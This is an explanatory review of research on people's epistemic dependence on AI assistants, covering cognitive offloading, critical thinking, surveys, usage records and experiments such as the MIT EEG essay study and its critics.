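# Epistemic dependence on AI assistants: evidence on cognitive offloading and critical thinking

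## What it means to depend on an AI assistant for one's beliefs

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, that answer questions and produce text on request. Many people now ask them questions they would once have worked out themselves or taken to a colleague, and they often believe the answers. Psychologists and educators worry that this habit makes people think less critically or leaves them less able to think without help. Philosophers ask when it is reasonable to hold a belief that rests on a machine's output. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks written with guidance from over 100 experts, described research on AI use and critical thinking as "nascent" and pointed to a shortage of long-term studies and of data on how people actually use these systems.

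Suppose an office manager wants to leave a cleaning contract early, but it has a clause under which she would owe six months' fees for cancelling. She pastes the clause into an assistant and asks whether it is enforceable. The assistant replies that a court would probably treat the charge as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, so she cancels and withholds the money.

The manager's belief about the clause is an example of epistemic dependence, because she relies on a source whose reasons she has not checked and, without legal training, mostly could not check. She would depend on a solicitor in much the same way, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that experts also depend on one another like this. In philosophy, deference means believing something because a source says it, and testimony means a speaker's telling someone that something is so, treated as a source of knowledge. Philosophers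 disagree about whether an assistant's output counts as testimony, and about how much a person can rely on others and still have epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs.

An office manager who asks an assistant a question about contract law also saves herself work. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined offloading as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires in order to reduce the mental demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Using an assistant stretches that definition a little, since typing a question is barely a physical action and the manager hands over a legal judgement rather than just a date to remember. The term now commonly means using any external aid to reduce the mental effort a task requires. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues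 (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, point out that offloading can free a person's attention for other work, and that any harm depends on whether the person is trying to learn the work they hand over. An office manager loses little by not practising contract law, but a trainee solicitor who asked the same question would miss practice she needs.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. A manager overrelies, for example, by believing an assistant that says a contract clause is unenforceable when it is in fact enforceable. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that someone who accepts a correct but mediocre answer has not, strictly speaking, overrelied, even though they may have done no critical thinking. Conversely, someone who uses an assistant's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding to leave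 it alone. Two related terms describe a person's attitude to the output, whether or not it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to lean too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own judgement.

### Less effort, weaker ability, badly grounded belief

People often conflate three claims about AI and thinking, each of which needs its own evidence: that users think less while using an assistant, that they become less able to think without it, and that the beliefs they come away with are poorly supported.

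To show that people make less effort when they use an assistant, researchers have to observe them during the task, or ask them about it, and compare them with people who have no assistant. Researchers can measure effort by time spent, steps taken or self-reports, and a disputed study at MIT used recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Effort can move from one part of a task to another, so a drop in one measure may not mean a drop overall.

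Showing that an assistant has weakened someone's ability requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well the person does a task when no AI is available, and comparing it with the same person's earlier results or with a group that never had the assistant. Maier and colleagues took this approach with 704 people, who practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on explicit request, and then took a test without it. Some participants received feedback between exercises on how much help they had been requesting and what that implied for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about half. Because the test followed the practice, the result concerns how well people learned in that session. The study did not test whether an existing skill fades over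 months, or whether people develop cognitive debt, the term Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT use for a lasting harm they suspect follows from letting an AI do one's thinking.

Badly grounded belief is harder to measure. A researcher would want to know how often the assistant is right about clauses like this one, what reason the manager had to trust it, and whether she could have noticed a mistake. They would still need a standard for good grounds, which no measurement can supply. A badly grounded belief can also be true. If the assistant's reply was a lucky guess, the manager is right about her contract but has no good reason to be confident. Studies that count only the wrong answers people accept leave out cases like hers.

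With small changes, the case can make any one of the claims true and the other two false.

Suppose a manager uses an AI assistant to answer a question about a contract clause in four minutes, when it would once have taken her an afternoon. She knows that the firm's solicitor has checked the assistant's last thirty answers on similar clauses and found them sound. She could never read a contract herself, so she has no skill to lose. Relying on the assistant has reduced her effort without causing any other problem.

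Or suppose she used to read contracts herself, and did it well. Now she asks the assistant for an analysis and spends the afternoon checking it against statutes and case reports. She works as hard as she ever did and has excellent grounds for what she concludes. But she no longer has to find the problem in a clause herself, and after a year, on a day when the assistant is down, she misses one she would once have caught.

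Suppose a person asks an AI assistant a legal question. She drafts her own analysis first and goes through the reply line by line, but the assistant is describing another country's law, and she doesn't think to ask which country's law it is. Her belief is badly grounded, even though she worked hard and lost none of her skills.

A brain recording that shows low effort therefore does not show what the person is able to do. Similarly, a poor result on an unaided exam does not show whether the student's beliefs were well grounded at the time.

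### What counts as critical thinking

Critical thinking, roughly, is the purposeful analysis and evaluation of information, but researchers define and measure it differently. Lee and colleagues, who surveyed people about using AI at work, took their definition from a classification of educational goals that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and others published in 1956. It has six activities. Applied to the contract, they look like this:

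- Knowledge is recalling ideas, such as the fact that courts sometimes refuse to enforce penalties.
- Comprehension is showing that one understands an idea, for instance by explaining what makes a charge a penalty.
- Application is putting the idea into practice, here by trying the rule on this particular clause.
- Analysis is contrasting and relating ideas, such as comparing six months' fees with what the cleaning company would really lose.
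- Synthesis is combining ideas, as when the manager draws the rule, the figures and the rest of the contract into one view of where she stands.
- Evaluation is judging ideas by criteria, including whether the assistant's reply is good enough to act on.

Lee and colleagues concede that this definition is "not uncontested". They preferred it partly because schools use it widely and it is short enough for a questionnaire. A rival framework, by contrast, has eight elements of thought, ten intellectual standards and eight intellectual virtues.

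The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry identifies "careful goal-directed thinking" as the common core of a list of seventeen definitions. It traces the educational use of the term to the American philosopher John Dewey, who in 1910 described accepting an idea as soon as it suggests itself as "uncritical thinking, the minimum of reflection". On this view, routinely applying an algorithm is not critical thinking either, and presumably neither is bare recall. The choice of definition affects how one interprets a result. If an assistant saves people from having to remember a rule, they do less of one of Bloom's six activities, but Dewey might see no loss.

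The same entry separates the abilities of a critical thinker from the dispositions that lead a person to use them. A manager who could assess the reply but doesn't bother lacks the disposition. Asking people how often they check an assistant's work is a much better way to detect this problem than to detect a loss of ability.

### Earlier worries about machines and thinking

The argument that automation erodes skill predates ChatGPT by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers who want to remove unreliable humans automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. Yet physical skills deteriorate without use, rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall, and an operator's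 understanding of a process develops only through use and feedback. The person who takes over in a crisis is therefore out of practice when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors might do well enough because they had once run the plant by hand, but that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. With AI assistants, failing ever to acquire an ability may matter more than losing one already learned.

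People who cite Bainbridge on AI mostly have this point about practice in mind, but she also made one about checking. A plant installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because a person whose judgement was not adequate for the decision has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's. The office manager is in the same position. She asked the assistant about the clause because she could not judge it herself.

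*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and a handful of earlier studies, and does not measure how fast or how far skills decline. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review later evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills but lose some cognitive ones, such as diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. The most discussed case involving AI comes from medicine and concerns image-reading software rather than a conversational assistant. Budzyń and colleagues found that after clinics introduced AI support for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Bengio and colleagues give this as a fall of about 6%, but it is six percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the original rate. Critics replied that the patients before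 and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only nineteen doctors took part, and that other measures of their performance did not significantly decline. The result justifies running better studies, but it is not strong evidence that AI support erodes doctors' skills.

Search engines prompted a similar worry about memory. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments and became the standard reference for the idea that the internet changes how people remember. It claimed that hard questions prime people to think of computers. It also claimed that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of the information itself and more about where to find it.

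Two replications have failed to support the priming claim. In the original experiment, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google", as though the word's meaning had distracted them. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 participants in 2017 and found no significant effect. They published the result in 2018 as one of 21 replications of social science experiments from *Nature* or *Science*. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too many times, had changed a memory task meant to keep participants' minds busy, and had used computer terms that were out of date, since the original data came from 2006. (Camerer and colleagues had asked the original team for materials beforehand and received none.) *No conclusive evidence that difficult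 general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports a further replication, which a group in Berlin ran with those objections in mind. The data from the 89 participants in the main analysis were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Most of the people who answered a closing question did say that they would look up a hard question online, so the habit seems real even if the priming effect is not.

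The memory claim has held up better, with a condition. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that people remembered less of what a computer had saved than of what it had deleted if a practice round had shown them that saving worked, but not if it had shown saving to be unreliable. The online replication atlas that carries FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory* entry lists only one replication of the 2011 study, the failed one from 2018, which a hurried reader could mistake for a verdict on the whole study. Margondai and colleagues cite the study "as lineage rather than evidence", which seems too harsh on the memory claim. The finding is still modest, because someone who offloads a saved fact instead of memorising it may be as good at memorising as ever. Schooler and Storm's condition is more interesting for AI assistants, because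 it suggests that people offload in response to how reliable an aid seems, and an assistant can seem more reliable than it is.

The largest body of evidence on everyday technology suggests that, contrary to the worries, using it is associated with better cognition in later life. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested whether a lifetime of exposure to digital technology worsens cognition, as the "digital dementia" hypothesis holds, or helps to preserve it. It pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50, with an average age of about 69. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and in studies that followed people over time, their rate of decline was 26% lower. Both associations remained after adjustment for education, income and health, and when the analysis was limited to the best studies.

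However, these studies were observational, and people whose memory is failing may well give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern. Benge and Scullin acknowledge that the direction of cause still needs testing. They go further in a policy brief, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), where they write that technology "likely supports cognitive health as people age". Joana Vanesa Pérez, a psychologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of technology can reduce the risk of cognitive impairment* (2025), noted that many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their use and did not record when it began. The studies were published between 2011 and 2024 and covered computers, smartphones and the internet, so the result is almost no evidence about asking an assistant for a judgement.

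How far this history applies to AI assistants depends on whether they are the same kind of aid as earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' skills, but also evidence that habitual use of satellite navigation predicts worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They argue that earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation and left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas an assistant can take over the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far, but it is a reason not to assume that assistants will improve skills as calculators did.

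What we can conclude about AI assistants therefore depends on the method of study. Surveys can show what people say about their own thinking and which of their answers go together, but not what caused them. Usage records show what people typed and what they did with the reply, but not what they thought of it. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant can show that the assistant made a difference for that task, over that period and among people like the participants. Philosophical arguments can establish which grounds would make it reasonable to believe an assistant, though other methods are needed to find out whether a given person has those grounds.

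## What surveys and usage records show

Much of the public discussion of AI and critical thinking goes back to a survey by Lee and colleagues. Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company that sells Copilot, and the seventh worked at Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. They discarded 14 low-effort responses, which left 319 participants. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

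Each participant described three real tasks they had done with AI, ideally one each for creating something, finding information and getting advice. This produced 936 usable examples, including a nurse's leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and a teacher's picture for a talk on hand washing. For each example, participants answered yes or no when asked if they had done any "reflective/critical thinking". They also rated how much effort each of Bloom's six activities had taken compared with working without AI, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", and could mark an activity as irrelevant.

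Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. The survey did not ask how often they had thought critically about similar tasks before they had AI, so it is hard to know whether that is low. It was also easy to answer "yes", because the question asked whether they had "ever" reflected while doing the task, and reflecting on the AI's output counted. Lee and colleagues had first shown participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email, to help them recognise it in their own work. A "yes" could therefore mean anything from glancing at an email's tone to checking a leaflet against a hospital's guidelines on diabetes, as the nurse did.

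The effort ratings lean more clearly in one direction. The table gives the percentage of examples with each rating, excluding those where the participant considered the activity irrelevant.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (recall) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Analysis | 72% | 24% | 4% |
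| Synthesis | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Participants found evaluation easier with AI in most examples, but they were at least three times as likely to call it harder as to call any other activity harder.

### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Lee and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a "yes" changed with each rating, with the others held constant. Higher confidence in the AI went with lower odds of a "yes" (coefficient -0.69), while higher confidence in oneself (0.26) and in evaluating the output (0.31) went with higher odds.

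The coefficient of -0.69 means that one more point of confidence in the AI multiplies the odds of reporting critical thinking by exp(-0.69), or about 0.5. For a participant with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on some task, the odds would fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 0.75, which is a chance of about 43%. One more point of confidence in her own ability would instead raise her chance from 60% to about 66%.

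This difference is large, but it doesn't show that trusting an AI makes people stop thinking. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation", and there are at least two other explanations. One is that some tasks are easy for an AI and need little thought from anyone. A participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional was confident that it could, and felt that critical thinking wasn't relevant. The survey did not measure how difficult or important each task was, so it cannot distinguish complacency from a sensible decision not to bother. The other explanation is that checking an AI's work reduces people's confidence in it, because they find mistakes. Participants rated their confidence after doing the task, so this could well account for some of the pattern.

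The positive coefficient for self-confidence also offers limited reassurance because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, confidence is not the same as expertise. Someone who overrates their knowledge of contract law may reflect on an assistant's reply without improving on it. Participants' general habit of reflecting on their work was also a strong predictor, which suggests that some of the differences between people in the survey existed before they used AI.

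### Where the effort goes

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and Lee and colleagues concluded from these explanations that AI changes what people spend effort on. In recall and comprehension, people spend less effort gathering information and more verifying it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws said that it tended to invent information to support whatever point he was making, and that checking by hand took up valuable time. In application, people spend less effort solving the problem and more fitting the AI's solution into the rest of their work. One programmer found that altering generated code to match his existing code took more effort than writing it himself would have. In analysis, synthesis and evaluation, people move from doing the task to overseeing it. They explain what they want, steer the AI towards it and judge the result, while remaining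 responsible for the work.

These descriptions are believable, but people seem to have saved effort overall on most tasks, and a minority used some of that saved effort for checking. "Shift" can wrongly suggest that they worked as hard as before on something different. Participants found recall easier in 72% of examples and harder in only 4%. Even evaluation, which should include checking, was harder in only 16%. In their explanations, 111 participants mentioned how quickly AI fetches information, and 56 mentioned having to verify it.

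Their reasons for checking or not checking were mostly practical. The most common motive for thinking critically, mentioned by 116 participants, was to avoid a bad outcome. A pharmacist double-checked her professional development record because an error might have led to her suspension. Only 13 participants mentioned wanting to improve their skills. As reasons for not thinking critically, 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative said he had little time to think about the results because he might lose his job if he missed his daily quota. Fifty-eight participants said they had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject, which is the difficulty with checking that Bainbridge described.

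One participant wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to colleagues who were responsible for it. She answered "no" to the question about critical thinking, but the copy may have been checked as well as before.

### Less effort and less thinking

Lee and colleagues give four possible explanations for why someone might say that an activity took less effort with AI. The person may have done just as much critical thinking but found it easier with the AI's support, handed the critical thinking to the AI, or simply done less of it. The person may also have meant that the task as a whole was easier, without considering the critical thinking separately.

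Only some of these would worry an educator, and the survey cannot show how common each one was. One woman, writing a complicated message to a colleague she didn't know, said that ChatGPT broke the problem down for her, which helped her work out what the message had to achieve. She saved effort and probably thought better, whereas the sales representative seems just to have thought less. Lee and colleagues also report that participants sometimes mistook less effort in using AI for less effort in critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's output. If satisfied users tend to make this mistake, some of the link between confidence in AI and low effort may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

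The phrase "atrophied and unprepared" comes from the introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper, where they summarise Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose the chance to practise. Headlines about the survey presented it as a finding about what AI does to people's minds. The survey could not have shown such an effect, because Lee and colleagues questioned each person once and did not test what anyone could do without AI. They also did not check whether the answers that participants accepted were right, so the survey did not measure overreliance either.

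The confusion comes partly from the paper's own wording. Its title refers to "confidence effects", and its list of contributions describes AI tools as "encouraging over-reliance", which is stronger than its own statement about causation allows. The survey shows only that regular users of AI say it makes most thinking at work easier, and that they are less likely to report thinking critically on tasks where they have confidence in AI.

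*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports a negative correlation between the use of AI tools and critical thinking skills among 666 people in the United Kingdom, but its questionnaire does not test skill. In all eight critical thinking questions, people rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare sources or how confident they are at spotting fake news. Four of the eight concern information or recommendations from AI tools, so people who use AI a lot because they trust it will tend to score lower almost by definition. The questions about use cover recommendation algorithms as well as virtual assistants, which makes the result hard to apply to ChatGPT in particular.

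The size of the correlation is also unclear. One table gives it as -0.49 and another as -0.68. Squaring these gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, 24% or 46%. Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, replaced a table that had duplicated another, but the corrected article still contains both figures. Gerlich concludes that AI use reduces critical thinking by increasing cognitive offloading. The survey measured all three at the same time, so it cannot establish which came first, and people who dislike checking sources may instead be keener on AI.

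### Study time on an online mathematics platform

People may also be unwilling to admit how they use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. The paper instead uses records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, which adapts to each student. The main dataset covers 3.2 million interactions between 2015 and 2025, from American fifth grade to college algebra.

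Rismanchian and colleagues compared how long students spent on two types of problem before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A word problem consists of text, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds. A graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because the student must read a plot and move parts of it around on the screen. Students and courses also changed over this period, but a weaker year group or a faster website should affect both types. If students speed up only on the word problems, chatbots become a likely explanation.

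Among college students, time spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to time spent on graph problems, which compounds to the reported 26.9% over eleven quarters. That figure is the end point of a fitted trend. Comparing the whole period after ChatGPT's release with the whole period before it gives a relative fall of 10%. High school students showed a somewhat larger decline than college students, at 31.3%, while middle school students showed a 9% decline and fifth graders showed no detectable change. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so the age pattern also fits the explanation.

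Students might also have become quicker at word problems for reasons other than AI use, such as better teaching. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues used a separate dataset of 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it alone. Among unsupervised students, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Among supervised students, the change was almost exactly zero. If students had become faster without AI, both groups should have improved, so AI use is the best explanation for the difference.

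The third step concerns what students learned. About one in thirty placement test questions is assigned at random rather than chosen to suit the student, and Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 supervised answers to these questions. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (a multiplier of 0.75, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.98). The chance of a correct answer fell by a smaller percentage than the odds. For a student who would have had a 60% chance, it fell to about 53%. The interval runs from about 46%, a serious loss, to just under 60%, hardly any loss.

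To test whether chance could have produced the result, Rismanchian and colleagues also shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels among the questions 1,000 times. An effect at least as large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold, and in 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty. The evidence that students learned less is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they spent less time.

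The odds of a correct answer on a word problem rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both this rise and the fall on supervised tests. This seems too strong, because two separate causes could produce the same pattern. If recent students read less well for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while using chatbots would hide the weakness on unsupervised ones. AI use would then explain only the rise.

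The records also contain no direct observation of AI use, which Rismanchian and colleagues infer from the timing, the type of problem and the effect of supervision. The students whose study time they measured were not the ones who took the placement test, so the data cannot show that students who hurried through word problems later failed to solve them. The data also cannot show how carefully students read the answers they copied, although Rismanchian and colleagues describe the pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which has a commercial interest in how schools respond to these findings, and the fifth has been an intern there.

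Even so, the ALEKS study is better evidence than either survey that people put in less effort when an assistant is available, because it records what students did over several years. It may show that students failed to learn something, but it reveals little about people who already have a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about such people in only one study, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The 95% interval for that study's estimate of the fall in detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

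## What experiments show: the MIT brain-recording study, its critics and later trials

Experiments can give better evidence of cause than surveys and usage records, because the researcher decides who gets an assistant. In the best-known experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a team at MIT recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays.

Fifty-four people from universities around Boston, 18 in each of three groups, completed three sessions. One group could use only ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Another could search with Google but saw no AI-generated answers, and the third wrote without tools. In each session they had 20 minutes to answer an essay question from the SAT, an American university admissions test. One question was whether we should always think before we speak.

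Each student wore a cap of electrodes that picked up tiny changes in voltage from the brain, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues used these signals to calculate connectivity, which is roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. If activity at the back of the head regularly precedes matching activity at the front, the two sites count as connected from back to front. The team repeated the calculation for slower and faster rhythms, which researchers call bands and label with Greek letters. Connectivity is a statistical relation between signals, so inferring how hard someone is thinking from it requires further argument.

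The unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, followed by the search users and then the ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users were also the least likely to feel that their essay was their own. In interviews after the first session, the researchers asked people to quote from the essay they had just finished. Sixteen of the 18 unaided writers and 15 of the 18 search users quoted a sentence correctly, but none of the ChatGPT users did.

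Kosmyna and colleagues put the term "cognitive debt" in the paper's full title. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to 1992, when a programmer named Cunningham used "debt" for what a software team takes on when it ships immature code to save time and risks trouble later. Other researchers have since used "cognitive debt" for a team's fading grasp of its own software, but the MIT study uses it for something that happens to an individual. Both uses imply that the harm appears later. The first three sessions could not test this because each participant kept the same tool throughout, so the claim in the title rests on a fourth session.

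### What the critics dispute

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna et al*, welcomed the study but argued that its conclusions go beyond its data. They calculated that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants, three times as many as it had. They assumed a moderate effect and required a 95% chance of detecting it, stricter than the 80% many researchers accept. Still, small studies miss real effects more often and tend to overestimate the effects they find. This is a serious problem for the brain recordings, and a worse one for comparisons of essays on a single topic, some of which rely on two to four essays per group. It matters much less for the quoting result, because the gap between none out of 18 and 16 out of 18 is far too wide to be due to chance.

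The EEG analysis also involved up to 1,000 separate statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about 50 "significant" differences even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's brain. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they applied a standard correction for this when they made multiple comparisons, but they don't give the level they used or explain how they chose which tests to run. Stanković and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the correction covered every test, and nobody outside the team can work out how many of the reported connections would still be significant if it did.

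The ranking of the three groups varies by frequency band. In some bands, the ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than the search users. Stanković and colleagues found that in the beta band, the ChatGPT users ranked above even the unaided writers by count of significant connections. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts show which group had stronger connections between more pairs of electrodes, not how active anyone's brain was overall.

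Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less engagement either. It could reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or low motivation. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), Kosmyna acknowledged that high connectivity may be a sign of deep engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or of feeling overwhelmed. People who draft an essay with ChatGPT probably work less hard than people who write one alone, as the survey by Lee and colleagues suggests, but the recordings add less to that evidence than their fame implies.

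The quoting result is the sturdiest in the study, but it does not fit the paper's theory well. Kosmyna and colleagues argue that cognitive activity falls as people rely more on outside tools. If so, the search users should have quoted less well than the unaided writers, but the two groups did not differ. A simpler explanation is that search users wrote their own sentences and ChatGPT users mostly did not, and people remember what they have composed better than what they have pasted. The result therefore gives no reason to think that anyone's memory had got worse. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The interviewers also asked people about the arguments in their essays, a better test, but the paper does not report the answers.

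### The fourth session

Eighteen people returned for another session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used ChatGPT. Everyone wrote on a topic they had written about before. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta bands than unaided writers had shown after practice. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as under-engagement that persisted after people stopped using ChatGPT.

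However, the practised writers had already done the task without tools three times, while the former ChatGPT users were trying it for the first time. It seems fairer to compare the former ChatGPT users' results with those from the unaided writers' first session, and on that comparison the former ChatGPT users had more connectivity. If three sessions with ChatGPT had left them worse than when they began, they should have had less connectivity than the unaided writers did in that first session. The gap between them and the practised writers therefore seems to reflect missed practice rather than harm from using ChatGPT.

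Even this comparison is shaky. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, pointed out in Scientific American that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding a group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool, to show how much of the change comes from familiarity. Participants' ability to quote their essays might have offered more evidence, but the MIT paper's results section reports that the former ChatGPT users did better in this session, while its discussion reports that the other group did.

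Kosmyna has been more cautious than many people who cite her. She told Scientific American that the study cannot address whether habitual chatbot use reshapes thinking in the long term. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists to avoid "dumb", "brain rot" and "brain damage". Their list also includes "impact negatively", although the paper's abstract states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". The paper warns of a "likely decrease in learning skills", while the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website refers more mildly to "any potential changes in learning skills". In August 2026, more than a year after the paper's release, MIT's page still listed it only as a preprint.

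### What people can do once the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance directly, and with far more people. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In each, they randomly gave some participants an assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. A control group did the same problems without AI. The researchers had loaded every problem and its solution into the assistant beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone.

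Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The table shows how participants did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
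| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in experiment 1 is not reliable. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying the assistant's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the groups started out alike, about 44 people stayed in the AI group who would have been dropped from the control group. If none of those 44 solved a single test problem, the other 141 must have averaged about 75%, no worse than the controls. In that extreme case, the exclusion rule would explain the whole difference.

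Liu and colleagues designed experiment 2 to fix this problem. Everyone first took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers based exclusions on that test instead. They lost similar shares of both groups, 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the pretest problems and removed it when the other group lost the assistant, in case the sudden change of screen had disrupted people's work. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points, or one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. This is good evidence that people did slightly worse after using the assistant, but weak evidence that they gave up more.

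Experiment 3 used SAT reading questions, five for practice and three for the test. The AI group did clearly worse and skipped more questions, but this was the smallest of the experiments, and the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips.

None of the three experiments can show whether the assistant damaged people's ability or they just missed some practice. With fractions, missed practice is a natural explanation. Liu and colleagues chose the task partly because people improve at it as they go, and the program showed the correct solution after every mistake. The control group therefore had a short lesson that people who copied answers mostly skipped. To separate the two explanations, the experiments needed another group that spent the first ten minutes on something unrelated. If people who had used AI did worse than that group, it would mean the AI had harmed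 them.

Missed practice explains the reading result less well, because five questions are unlikely to make anyone a noticeably better reader. It seems more likely that people tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People may also have been annoyed to lose a helper without warning, in a study that paid them the same either way. Both explanations concern willingness rather than ability, and either effect might be gone by the next morning. The researchers tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI, which is closer to the evidence needed to show weakened ability.

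### Accepting wrong answers

Those experiments could not show what people do when an AI is wrong, because the assistant had the correct solutions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

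Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on these puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others, at random. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose treating the AI as a System 3, which can support the other two or replace them. They call this replacement cognitive surrender.

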